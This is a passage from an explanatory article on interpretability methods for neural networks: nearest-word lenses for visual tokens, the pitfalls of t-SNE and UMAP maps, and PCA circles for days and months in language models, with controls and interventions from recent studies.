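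Fan and colleagues found far fewer interpretable tokens with a stricter test. For each visual token inside a labelled object's bounding box, they checked whether the object's exact label was among the five nearest input embeddings. This was the case for about 2% of the tokens at the input and about 10% after the seventh layer. The test is probably too strict, since it would reject "wheel" for a patch of a car, but the results show how strongly the share of interpretable tokens depends on what counts as a match.

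Krojer and colleagues ran two controls that help to separate chance from learning. For the first, they examined a connector after only 100 training steps, using the same pool and judge. About 12% of its visual tokens were interpretable, compared with 71% at the end of training. The lenient judge and the visual vocabulary can't account for the whole score, because both were the same at the start. (Networks with random weights provide a similar control in studies of single units.)

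For the second control, the researchers trained a model to say only whether an object was in the top or bottom half of an image. Its visual tokens shared none of their five nearest neighbours with those of the captioning model, yet GPT-5 still judged about 38% of them interpretable. The words it accepted were a few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A model can therefore score in the thirties without specific descriptions. LatentLens's averages for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and another large model were also in this range, at 33–35%, before the correction for hubs.

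Other checks varied the training. Replacing the connector with a single matrix barely changed the score, and training on one-sentence captions lowered it by 2.5 points. Changing the random seed had little effect on the score but replaced about half of the top five neighbours. The new neighbours were similar in meaning to the old ones, so the general subject of a description is more reliable than its exact words.

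Krojer and colleagues do not report showing the judge one patch with the words retrieved for another, which would be the most direct test of chance. They also do not restrict EmbeddingLens and LogitLens to words found in captions, or compare Visual Genome with an equally large collection of text on other subjects. The researchers checked GPT-5's judgements themselves. The rise during training is good evidence that visual tokens come to resemble relevant words, but without these controls the size of LatentLens's lead over the other methods is uncertain.

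### From a fitting word to its use

Even a perfect description would not show that the model uses the meaning described. The combination of LLaMA3 and DINOv2 has the highest share of interpretable tokens in the table above and the worst captions.

One reason is that a neighbour accounts for only part of a vector. In several models, the cosine similarity between a visual token and its nearest neighbour at layer 16 was often around 0.4 or lower. At 0.4, the part of the visual token in the neighbour's direction makes up 0.4² = 16% of the token's squared length. The other 84% is at right angles to the neighbour, and later layers may depend on it.

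Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, show how large the mismatch can be. They studied continuous prompts, lists of vectors that researchers train and place before a language model's input to make it perform a task. Their training minimised

task error + γ × distance from the embeddings of a chosen text

where γ sets how closely the prompt must stay to the text. The text was either an instruction for a different task or a random sentence. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the resulting prompts reached 91.9% accuracy on average, compared with 92.4% for prompts trained without the second term. Yet the words nearest to their vectors reproduced the irrelevant text almost perfectly. Many different vectors have the same nearest word, and training had found ones that also did the task. Connectors have no such incentive to produce misleading neighbours,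 so the experiment shows what is possible, not how often it happens with images.

When a reviewer asked whether LatentLens's neighbours influence the model's behaviour, Krojer and colleagues said they did not know. They had tried setting interpretable or uninterpretable visual tokens to zero and comparing the effects on captions, but considered the results too preliminary to publish.

Feucht and colleagues did test their own method by intervention. They ran it backwards to find a direction for a word, such as v_ant for "ant", then changed the hidden state h of every visual token in every layer to

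h′ = h − λ v_ant + αλ v_iPod

where λ measures how much of v_ant is present in h, and α sets the strength of the replacement. Tokens with no trace of "ant" stay almost the same. Given a photograph of an ant, the edited model described an iPod resting on a plant stem. In another photograph, replacing "tractor" with "revolver" led to a description of a revolver modified to look like a classic car, apparently because the wheels and number plate were still represented. The edits worked best with α above 1, which suggests that the subtraction left some information about the original object behind. These results show that the directions affect captions, but they don't test the neighbours that LatentLens retrieves.

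Removing whole tokens can show which of them matter. In LLaVA-1.5, Fan and colleagues removed a large group of repetitive tokens, about 30% of the total, whose nearest words were meaningless fragments. The average benchmark score rose from 52.7 to 53.7, whereas removing the same number of other visual tokens lowered it to 50.1. In this case, the tokens without sensible neighbours also had little influence, although several newer models have no such group.

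*Where To Look?* (2026) reports, however, that some visual tokens outside the object in question strongly affect a model's answer. A word that fits such a token's patch would not explain this effect. Krojer and colleagues expect that pushing a visual token towards a different neighbour would often change the caption, but they have not tested this.

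## A t-SNE map of image features and what its clusters show

A t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) map shows thousands of inputs at once, while a nearest-neighbour list describes one query at a time. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced the method in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*.

In *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, Karpathy ran 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set through a convolutional network and recorded the activations of a layer with 4,096 units, the same number as AlexNet's last hidden layer. t-SNE reduced each activation vector to two coordinates, and Karpathy drew a small copy of the photograph at those coordinates.

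If a map like this shows a patch of birds and a patch of ships with a gap between them, a viewer may conclude that the network's activation vectors for birds form a compact group, far from those for ships. How much of that conclusion is justified depends on how t-SNE positions the points.

### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE first converts the distances between activation vectors into probabilities. If xᵢ is the activation vector of image i, the probability that image i would pick image j as its neighbour is

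p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over every image k except i. Close images get a high probability and distant ones almost none. The width σᵢ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance, and the algorithm sets it separately for each image. To do so, it needs a number from the user, the perplexity, which is usually between 5 and 50. It then searches for the width at which

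2^H = perplexity, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

The perplexity is roughly an image's effective number of neighbours. If image i's probability were spread equally over 30 images, its perplexity would be 30. The width is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones, so every image has about the same effective number of neighbours, however far away they are.

The algorithm then combines the probabilities for the two directions, where n is the number of images:

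pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

On the map, where image i has position yᵢ, similarity follows a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images. The reason for the change is that a plane has too little room. Ten-dimensional space can hold 11 points that are all equally far from one another, but a plane can hold only three. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the available space by 1,024 in ten dimensions, but by only 4 in a plane. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. In an older method, SNE, similarity on the map fell with distance d as exp(−d²), and many small attractions crushed the points together in the middle.

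The newer formula, 1/(1 + d²), has a heavier tail, meaning it falls more slowly at large distances. For a similarity of 0.5 (before dividing by the sum), two points must be 0.83 apart under the old formula and 1 apart under the new one. For a similarity of 0.01, the distances are 2.1 and 9.9. Close neighbours therefore stay close, while moderately dissimilar images move much further apart. This opens gaps between groups, so the width of a gap is partly due to the formula.

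t-SNE looks for positions that make the q values match the p values. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Separating true neighbours adds a lot to C, because the pair then has a large p and a small q. Placing two dissimilar images side by side adds less, because their p is close to zero. It raises C mainly by leaving a smaller share of q for other pairs.

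The points start at random positions near the centre. At each step, the algorithm moves point i in the direction

Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yⱼ − yᵢ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Two points attract each other if they are less similar on the map than in the data (p > q), and repel each other if they are more similar (p < q). In the first steps, the algorithm multiplies every p by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, and a later version used 12 for the first 250. The extra attraction pulls similar points into tight clumps, which leaves empty space for the clumps to move past one another. Because C has many local minima, runs from different random starts can produce different maps.

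Van der Maaten and Hinton tested t-SNE on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, using pixels rather than activations. The ten digits formed almost perfectly separate groups, although the algorithm had no access to the labels, which they used only to colour the points. In a variant that used all 60,000 images to compute the similarities, a nearest-neighbour classifier had an error rate of 5.13% on the map positions, compared with 5.75% on the original 784 pixel values.

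UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is the main alternative to t-SNE and is faster on large datasets. According to *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP first builds a weighted graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. It then arranges the map to minimise the cross-entropy, another measure of mismatch, between this graph and a similar one for the map. *qSNE* describes the two methods as very similar and attributes their differences to parameter choices and approximations.

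### Clusters in the data appear on the map

In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that, with suitable settings, the points of each well-separated cluster shrink exponentially fast into a small ball on the map during t-SNE's early exaggeration phase. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) point out in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that this doesn't rule out two clusters shrinking into the same place.

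Arora and colleagues closed the gap by also tracking the centres of the clusters. They assume that distances within a cluster are close to a typical value. They also assume that the squared distance between points in different clusters exceeds the typical squared distance within either cluster by a factor that grows with log n. Under these conditions, t-SNE very probably produces a map on which each point is at least twice as far from any point in another cluster as from any point in its own.

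t-SNE can show clusters as separate islands even when their centres are much closer together than the radius of each cluster. For round Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters in d dimensions, the centres need to be about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while each cluster's radius is about d^(1/2). In 4,096 dimensions, these values are 8 and 64, so the clusters can overlap heavily as balls. PCA often merges such clusters into a single cloud.

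If the activation vectors for birds and ships form clusters of this kind, a t-SNE map should separate them. But a viewer has to infer clusters in the data from separate groups of points on the map, and these theorems don't cover that inference.

### The same map from strong and weak clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that the step can fail. To measure how strongly a dataset is clustered, they use the silhouette score. For a point i, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

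s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the dataset's score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 if clusters are compact and far apart, about 0 if there is hardly any separation, and negative if points are closer to another cluster than to their own.

Suppose a dataset has two clusters, with a squared distance of 1 between any two points in the same cluster and 9 between any two points in different clusters. The distances are 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Now add 100 to every squared distance.

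| | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | √1 = 1 | √9 = 3 | 0.67 |
| After adding 100 to each squared distance | √101 ≈ 10.05 | √109 ≈ 10.44 | 0.04 |

By this measure, the clusters have almost vanished. But the neighbour probabilities stay the same, because

exp(−(D + 100)/2σ²) = exp(−100/2σ²) × exp(−D/2σ²)

for any squared distance D. The factor exp(−100/2σ²) appears in every term of the formula for p(j|i), above and below the line, so it cancels. With σ = 1, for example, a point is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely to pick a given member of its own cluster as a given member of the other, both before and after the change. Since the probabilities are the same, each point also keeps the same width at any given perplexity. t-SNE uses nothing else from the data, so the two datasets have exactly the same set of possible maps.

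One easy way to construct such a dataset is to give each point its own extra coordinate, equal to √50 for that point and 0 for all others. Any two points then differ by √50 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. In a network, the equivalent would be for each photograph to produce a large amount of activation that no other photograph shares.

Multiplying all distances by a constant has no effect on the map either, because the widths σᵢ scale with them. Bergam and colleagues combine the two operations. They shrink a dataset until its largest squared distance is, say, 0.01, and then add 1 to every squared distance. All points are now almost equally far apart, but the possible maps are the same as for the original data. They use this to prove that any dataset with a positive silhouette score has the same possible maps as other datasets whose scores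 are arbitrarily close to zero.

They built such an impostor for a standard biological dataset that describes each of 2,638 blood cells with 50 numbers. The impostor's clusters were far weaker, but the two t-SNE maps were practically indistinguishable. Researchers often apply PCA before t-SNE, which means the equality is no longer exact. In tests on simulated data, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

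Adding a constant to the distances doesn't change their order, so every cell in the impostor has the same nearest neighbours, in the same order, as in the original. The impostor's clusters are real in the sense that a cell's closest neighbours belong to the same group, but those neighbours are only slightly closer than all the other cells. The map shows which cells are closest to each other more reliably than how much closer they are.

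### Different maps from nearly identical data

The same construction shows that nearly identical datasets can produce very different maps. Suppose one dataset's map has five islands and another's, with the same number of points, is a ring. Shrinking the squared distances in both datasets and adding 1 puts them all between 1 and 1.01. The two datasets now differ by at most 1% in any squared distance, yet one can still produce the islands and the other the ring. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 points at nearly equal distances, obtaining a variety of strikingly different maps by changing the distances very slightly.

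These examples are artificial, but distances in many high-dimensional datasets are nearly equal, as described in the earlier discussion of hubs, so small differences can determine the whole layout.

Adding a single point can also hide clusters in a t-SNE map. The researchers drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them as expected. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the map. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed. The effect persisted with 5,000 points.

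The added point is an extreme hub. If n points all have a squared distance of 1 from one another, their squared distance from the mean is 1/2 − 1/(2n), so the mean is every point's nearest neighbour. With 400 such points and a perplexity of 30, the formulas above imply that about 55% of each point's neighbour probability goes to the added point. This leaves little for the other members of each point's own cluster, and the map mostly reflects the shared link to the hub. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point of this kind, although several could change the shapes of its clusters.

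Bergam and colleagues also tested 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, using vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points, each a mixture of several articles' vectors and the centre of a large group, roughly halved the silhouette score of the articles on the t-SNE map. They chose these points to damage the map, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary data contain such points. But hubs do occur in real data, such as the LatentLens pool.

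### Lost outliers

An outlier is a point far from all the others. Whatever the data, t-SNE can't place one very far from the other points on its map. Bergam and colleagues measure the widest empty strip that separates one point from the rest, and divide it by the diameter of the rest or by 1, whichever is larger. For large datasets, they prove that this ratio can't exceed about 3.27 on any map where t-SNE has stopped moving the points. In their experiments, the ratio was rarely above 0.2, and some outliers ended up inside the main cloud of points.

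This is because t-SNE makes the values of p(j|i) add up to 1 for every point i, even if its nearest neighbour is a thousand times further away than any other point's. After the averaging step, each point therefore has a total p of at least 1/(2n), which pulls it towards the others. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this rule because an outlier would otherwise have almost no effect on C and its position in the map would be arbitrary.

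In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the frauds from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them in. On a map like Karpathy's, a photograph with a highly unusual activation vector could likewise appear among ordinary ones, with nothing to alert the viewer.

### Misleading sizes, distances and clumps

t-SNE can distort the relative sizes of clusters even in very simple data. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) showed this in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* by applying the method to datasets whose structure they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map, because t-SNE adjusts the width σᵢ to the local density. A large patch of birds therefore doesn't mean that the network represents birds in a more varied way than ships.

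The distances between clusters on the map were also unreliable. The researchers placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, the map showed this difference fairly well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried reproduced the difference.

They also plotted 500 random points from a single Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2 the map had dramatic clumps, although the data had no clusters, and at a perplexity of 30 the points were spread evenly. Someone who tries several settings and keeps the map with the clearest groups may therefore choose one whose groups are only noise.

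### The dispute over maps of cells

Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP to plot cells by the activity of their genes, and the most detailed argument about such maps comes from their field. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the map. They measured the mismatch by the Jaccard distance,

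1 − (number of cells on both lists) / (number of cells on at least one list)

which averaged more than 0.7. At exactly 0.7, the two lists would have about 14 of their 30 cells in common. The mismatch generally increased with the size of the dataset. The researchers also found that groups of cells at equally small distances from one another could look just as scattered on the map as groups at equally large distances.

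To show how arbitrary the shapes can be, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. They checked how well each map preserved the average distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant map scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on these measures. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, but argued that it relied on the wrong measures. t-SNE and UMAP don't aim to preserve distances, and people mostly use them to find groups. The researchers instead measured how well each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map predict its type, and how many of those neighbours are also among its ten nearest in the original data.

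| Map | Cell type predicted correctly | Original neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE and UMAP | over 90% | 15–40% |
| PCA and the elephant | under 62% | under 5% |

So most of a point's neighbours on a t-SNE map are not its neighbours in the original data, but they belong to the same group. Earlier studies had defined the cell types by clustering the same data, which weakens this evidence. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

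They also found that silhouette scores were much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. Bergam and colleagues would call this exaggeration. Lause and colleagues take it to suggest that the original distances are a poor standard, because noise in thousands of dimensions hides the groups. Both can be right, since independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change a t-SNE map, as the example with 100 shows. Bergam and colleagues accept that this can be useful. If the added amount is noise, the map reveals groups that were hard to see. But the map looks the same if that amount reflects real differences between individual images, and then it hides how large those differences are.

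The two sides disagree less about practice than the titles of their papers suggest. Lause and colleagues advise against using the maps for quantitative analysis and recommend testing any hypothesis on the original data. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by participants in a seminar on these methods. They defend the maps as a way to form hypotheses and spot errors, and report that the maps have revealed wrong labels, duplicated samples and clusters of retracted papers.

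### The limits of any flat map

A better algorithm could avoid some of these problems, but a plane can't always represent neighbourhoods correctly. Suppose we want neighbours to be less than 1 unit apart on the map and all other pairs to be at least 1 unit apart. This is impossible if an image has six or more neighbours and no two of them are neighbours of each other, because a plane has room for only five points that are less than 1 unit from the image and at least 1 unit from one another.

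Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove a general version. They represent a dataset as a graph in which a link joins each pair of neighbours, and they allow some overlap, so that non-neighbours only have to be at least α units apart. For more than 82 points, all but a tiny fraction of possible graphs need a space of dimension at least

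(log n − 2 log 2) / (2 log(8/α))

This grows without limit as n increases, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for all datasets.

The formula is less decisive for a particular map. For 50,000 images and α = 1, it gives a lower bound of about 2.3. The proof defines dimension by how many small balls can cover a larger one, which gives a plane dimension 3, so the bound excludes a plane only above about a million points. Snoeck and colleagues cite an older result that is much stronger for ordinary Euclidean space. If no overlap is allowed, nearly all graphs need at least n/15 dimensions, or more than 3,300 for 50,000 points. But "nearly all graphs" mostly means graphs in which about half of all pairs are neighbours, whereas an image in a large collection has only a few close neighbours. For sparse graphs in which every point has the same number of links, the required dimension also grows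 with n, but more slowly. These results rule out a general guarantee, but the errors in a given map still have to be measured.

### Checks in the original space

Karpathy added such a check to one version of the map, in which the photographs fill a regular grid. The colour of a line between adjacent photographs shows the distance between their full 4,096-number vectors, from black for close to bright red for far apart. A red line inside an apparent cluster means that the map has placed together images that the network represents quite differently. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a software package that shows such distortions in t-SNE and UMAP plots.

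To test whether birds form a group, a researcher can find each bird photograph's nearest neighbours among the full activation vectors and count how many are birds. The researcher can then measure how separate birds are from ships by comparing the distances between birds with the distances from birds to ships. Both checks have the problems of Euclidean distance, so it makes sense to look first for units with very large variance and for images that appear on very many neighbour lists. Unusual images are easier to find by ranking all images by distance to their nearest neighbour.

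Recomputing the map with several perplexities and random starts can expose unstable clusters. A stable cluster may still be an artefact, so it helps to run the same procedure on random vectors with the same mean and variances as the activations. If these also form clusters, the clusters in the real map are weak evidence of real groups in the activations.

If a clustering algorithm's groups match the islands on the map, the match is often not independent evidence for the islands. Chari and Pachter note that common software packages for cell data pass the same nearest-neighbour graph to the clustering algorithm and the plotting algorithm, so the two can agree even if the graph is misleading. Linderman and Steinerberger raise a similar concern about spectral clustering, which groups points using a matrix of their similarities, because t-SNE's early phase can behave in almost the same way.

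One measure is not enough to assess the clusters. In the example with squared distances of 101 and 109, every point's nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster, so a neighbour count would be perfect even though the silhouette score is 0.04. The neighbour count supports the claim that the activations distinguish birds from ships, but showing that birds are far from ships also requires the distances.

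## Days of the week on a circle in principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) also turns activation vectors into points on a plane, but it uses a fixed projection, so it can't widen the gaps between groups as t-SNE does. In 2024, researchers used PCA to show that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. The picture alone doesn't justify the natural conclusion that these models do date arithmetic by moving around the circle.

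### How PCA chooses its directions

PCA begins with centring, which means subtracting from each coordinate its average over all inputs. From the n centred vectors x₁, …, xₙ, it computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

This is a table whose entry in row a and column b is the average product of coordinates a and b. The first principal component is the direction along which the projected data have the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, the vectors w that C stretches or shrinks without turning:

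Cw = λw

The eigenvalue λ is the variance along w. Dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of the variance that the component keeps.

The four vectors (13, 23), (7, 17), (11, 19) and (9, 21) have a mean of (10, 20), so centring them gives (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both centred coordinates have a variance of 5, and the average of their product is 4. The first component points along (1, 1), with a variance of 9, and the second along (1, −1), with a variance of 1. The first component alone keeps 90% of the variance, but it puts (11, 19) and (9, 21) at the same point.

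Distances on a PCA plot are never longer than in the original space, so a gap between two groups on the plot also exists in that space. Groups that overlap on the plot may still be far apart along a direction it leaves out. Because the plot shows a plane in the activation space, researchers can change an activation vector within that plane, leave the rest of the vector alone and run the remaining layers to see how the output changes. A t-SNE map doesn't allow this, because a position on it doesn't correspond to any particular activation vector.

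### Finding the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that language models represent with several directions at once. They took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped the features that pointed in similar directions. For each group, they rebuilt the hidden states from that group's features alone and applied PCA to the result.

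One group of features in layer 7 of GPT-2 was active on the names of days. The first principal component mainly reflected how strongly the features were active, but the second and third together showed the seven days in a circle, in order. Other GPT-2 groups gave circles for the months and the years of the twentieth century, and groups in Mistral gave circles for days and months. The researchers chose the components that showed the circles most clearly. As a check, they scored 1,000 groups on whether their two-dimensional patterns could be split into simpler parts. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

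Engels and colleagues then tested date arithmetic with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than the others.

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

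GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle but does no better than guessing when it has to calculate with them, so a model can have the circle without being able to use it for calculation.

### Moving a day around the circle

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers intervened on the hidden state of the day or month in the prompt. They reduced the hidden states to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They then moved the prompt's day to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the model used this plane, changing Monday to Friday in "Two days from Monday is" should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday.

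In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score was on average 2.58 higher than the original answer's, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. The plane found through the sparse autoencoder gave a difference of 2.01, or odds of about 7 to 1. At layer 6, that plane gave a difference of 2.32, but the circle fitted at layer 8 had no effect.

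These results are good evidence that later layers read the day from the plane, but they don't show that the model adds two days by rotating the point two steps. Moving the point to Friday's position gives later layers the information that the day is Friday, and this would work just as well if the model stored the days at seven arbitrary points in the plane.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, adds differently. For "six months after August", it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18. The input months are arranged in a circle at their own token, but the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22–25.

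They tested this account with activation patching. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from month questions into addition prompts produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The same 28 neurons (entries in the middle list of layer 18's MLP) contribute to both tasks, and setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

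The model uses circles for the addition, but their periods include 2, 5 and 10, not 7 or 12. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 have the same position. Someone who had seen only the circle of months would probably have guessed the wrong algorithm.

### A circle from similarities alone

The days form a circle on a PCA plot whenever the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week and nearby days are sufficiently more similar than distant ones. A 7 by 7 table of the dot products between the days' vectors is enough to calculate their positions on the plot, because the table has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a constant factor.

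Number the days j = 0 to 6, let c_m be the dot product between days m steps apart, and let θ = 2π/7. Multiplying row j of the table by the pattern cos θj gives

c₀ cos θj + Σ c_m [cos θ(j + m) + cos θ(j − m)]

where m runs from 1 to 3. The bracket equals 2 cos θm cos θj, so the whole expression is λ cos θj, with

λ = c₀ + 2c₁ cos θ + 2c₂ cos 2θ + 2c₃ cos 3θ

The cosine pattern is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the sine pattern, with the same eigenvalue λ. Plotting one against the other puts day j at angle θj on a perfect circle. Centring doesn't change this, since both patterns already average to zero.

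Suppose the dot product is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for adjacent days, 0.3 for days two steps apart and 0.2 for days three steps apart. The first sine and cosine pair then has an eigenvalue of 1.25. The pairs that go round the circle two and three times a week have eigenvalues of 0.44 and 0.20. The first two components keep 66% of the variance and show the days on a circle in calendar order. The next two also show a circle, but in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

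The derivation does not depend on what the model computes. The circle does give some information, because if all pairs of days were equally similar, all the eigenvalues would be equal and PCA would not favour the calendar order. That order is also unlikely to arise by chance, since seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring direction. But a table of similarities would provide the same evidence.

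*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result and traces the similarities to ordinary text. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. The months also formed a circle in systems like Word2Vec, trained on Wikipedia, which learn only from how often words occur near one another, although these systems have no layers for date arithmetic.

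The months still formed a circle when the researchers removed the data on how often months occur near other months. Many other words are seasonal, and their occurrences are enough to put the months in order. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other kinds of symmetry, including one that explains why learned vectors for musical chords follow the circle of fifths.

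### The space between the days

Drawing the days on a circle also suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday represent times in between, such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. In prompts that gave a clock time and a day, the shifts were at most 6.3°, while adjacent days were 44–60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

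The researchers also moved the hidden state around the circle at a constant speed, starting from layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and that the curve joining them is mostly interpolation. Part of the stepped pattern came from the scores for the day names, and an output that changes little is not a fully reliable sign of a natural state, so the failure to change the predicted hour is stronger evidence against a continuous clock.

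### Curves from random walks

PCA can produce regular curves even from data with no meaningful pattern. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus an independent random step. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k keeps a share of

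6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. This is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The position at step t of n along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n), so any two components trace a smooth Lissajous curve, the kind of figure that two oscillations at different speeds produce. Since cos 2a = 2 cos² a − 1, the first two components of a random walk form a neat parabola. The researchers confirmed the prediction with 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions.

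They studied plots of a network's weights during training, which show similar curves, but the lesson also applies to activations recorded in sequence. If each point is close to the one before, we should expect the plotted components to explain a high share of the variance and the path to be smooth.

Small differences in timing can have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example from neuroscience in which every neuron responds with the same bump-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i is shifted in time by a small amount τᵢ. Its response is approximately

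aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where aᵢ is the neuron's strength and z′ is the slope of the signal. PCA then finds a second component shaped like the slope, and further terms add more wave-like components, although the neurons encode only one signal. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on a paper by Shinn, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that PCA optimises a particular statistic of the data, which need not agree with the most intuitive explanation.

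As with t-SNE maps, a control without the claimed relationship helps. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared how a model arranges words for states of water with how it arranges temperatures. The correlation between the two arrangements was 0.62, but randomly shuffling the labels still gave 0.31 on average, so a correlation of 0.3 would not have been evidence that the arrangements were related.

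### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested a curve much more thoroughly. It examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, although its input is tokens, without their lengths.

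The researchers averaged the hidden states after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the counts lay in order along a twisting curve. The curve's shape alone would be weak evidence, because nearby counts have similar vectors, and because sine and cosine patterns explained nearly as much variance as the principal components.

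The interventions were more informative. Removing the space spanned by the leading components greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. In another test, the model had reached 42 characters in a text with a limit of 50, and the next word needed ten more. The researchers replaced the average vector for 42 with that for another count c:

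h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

They also identified a computation that uses the curve's shape. Some attention heads transform the vectors so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product between the two is then large when the line is almost full, so the head attends to the previous line break. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output gives a precise estimate of the space left. If the model stored each quantity along a single direction, the dot product would only multiply the two numbers and would not peak when the line is almost full.

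This account led to a successful test on unusual text. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted line-break prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and many of the most disruptive were related to code. The insertion test supports the account of the heads, but the substitutions within six dimensions are more direct evidence about the curve.

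### When the simplified version fails on new data

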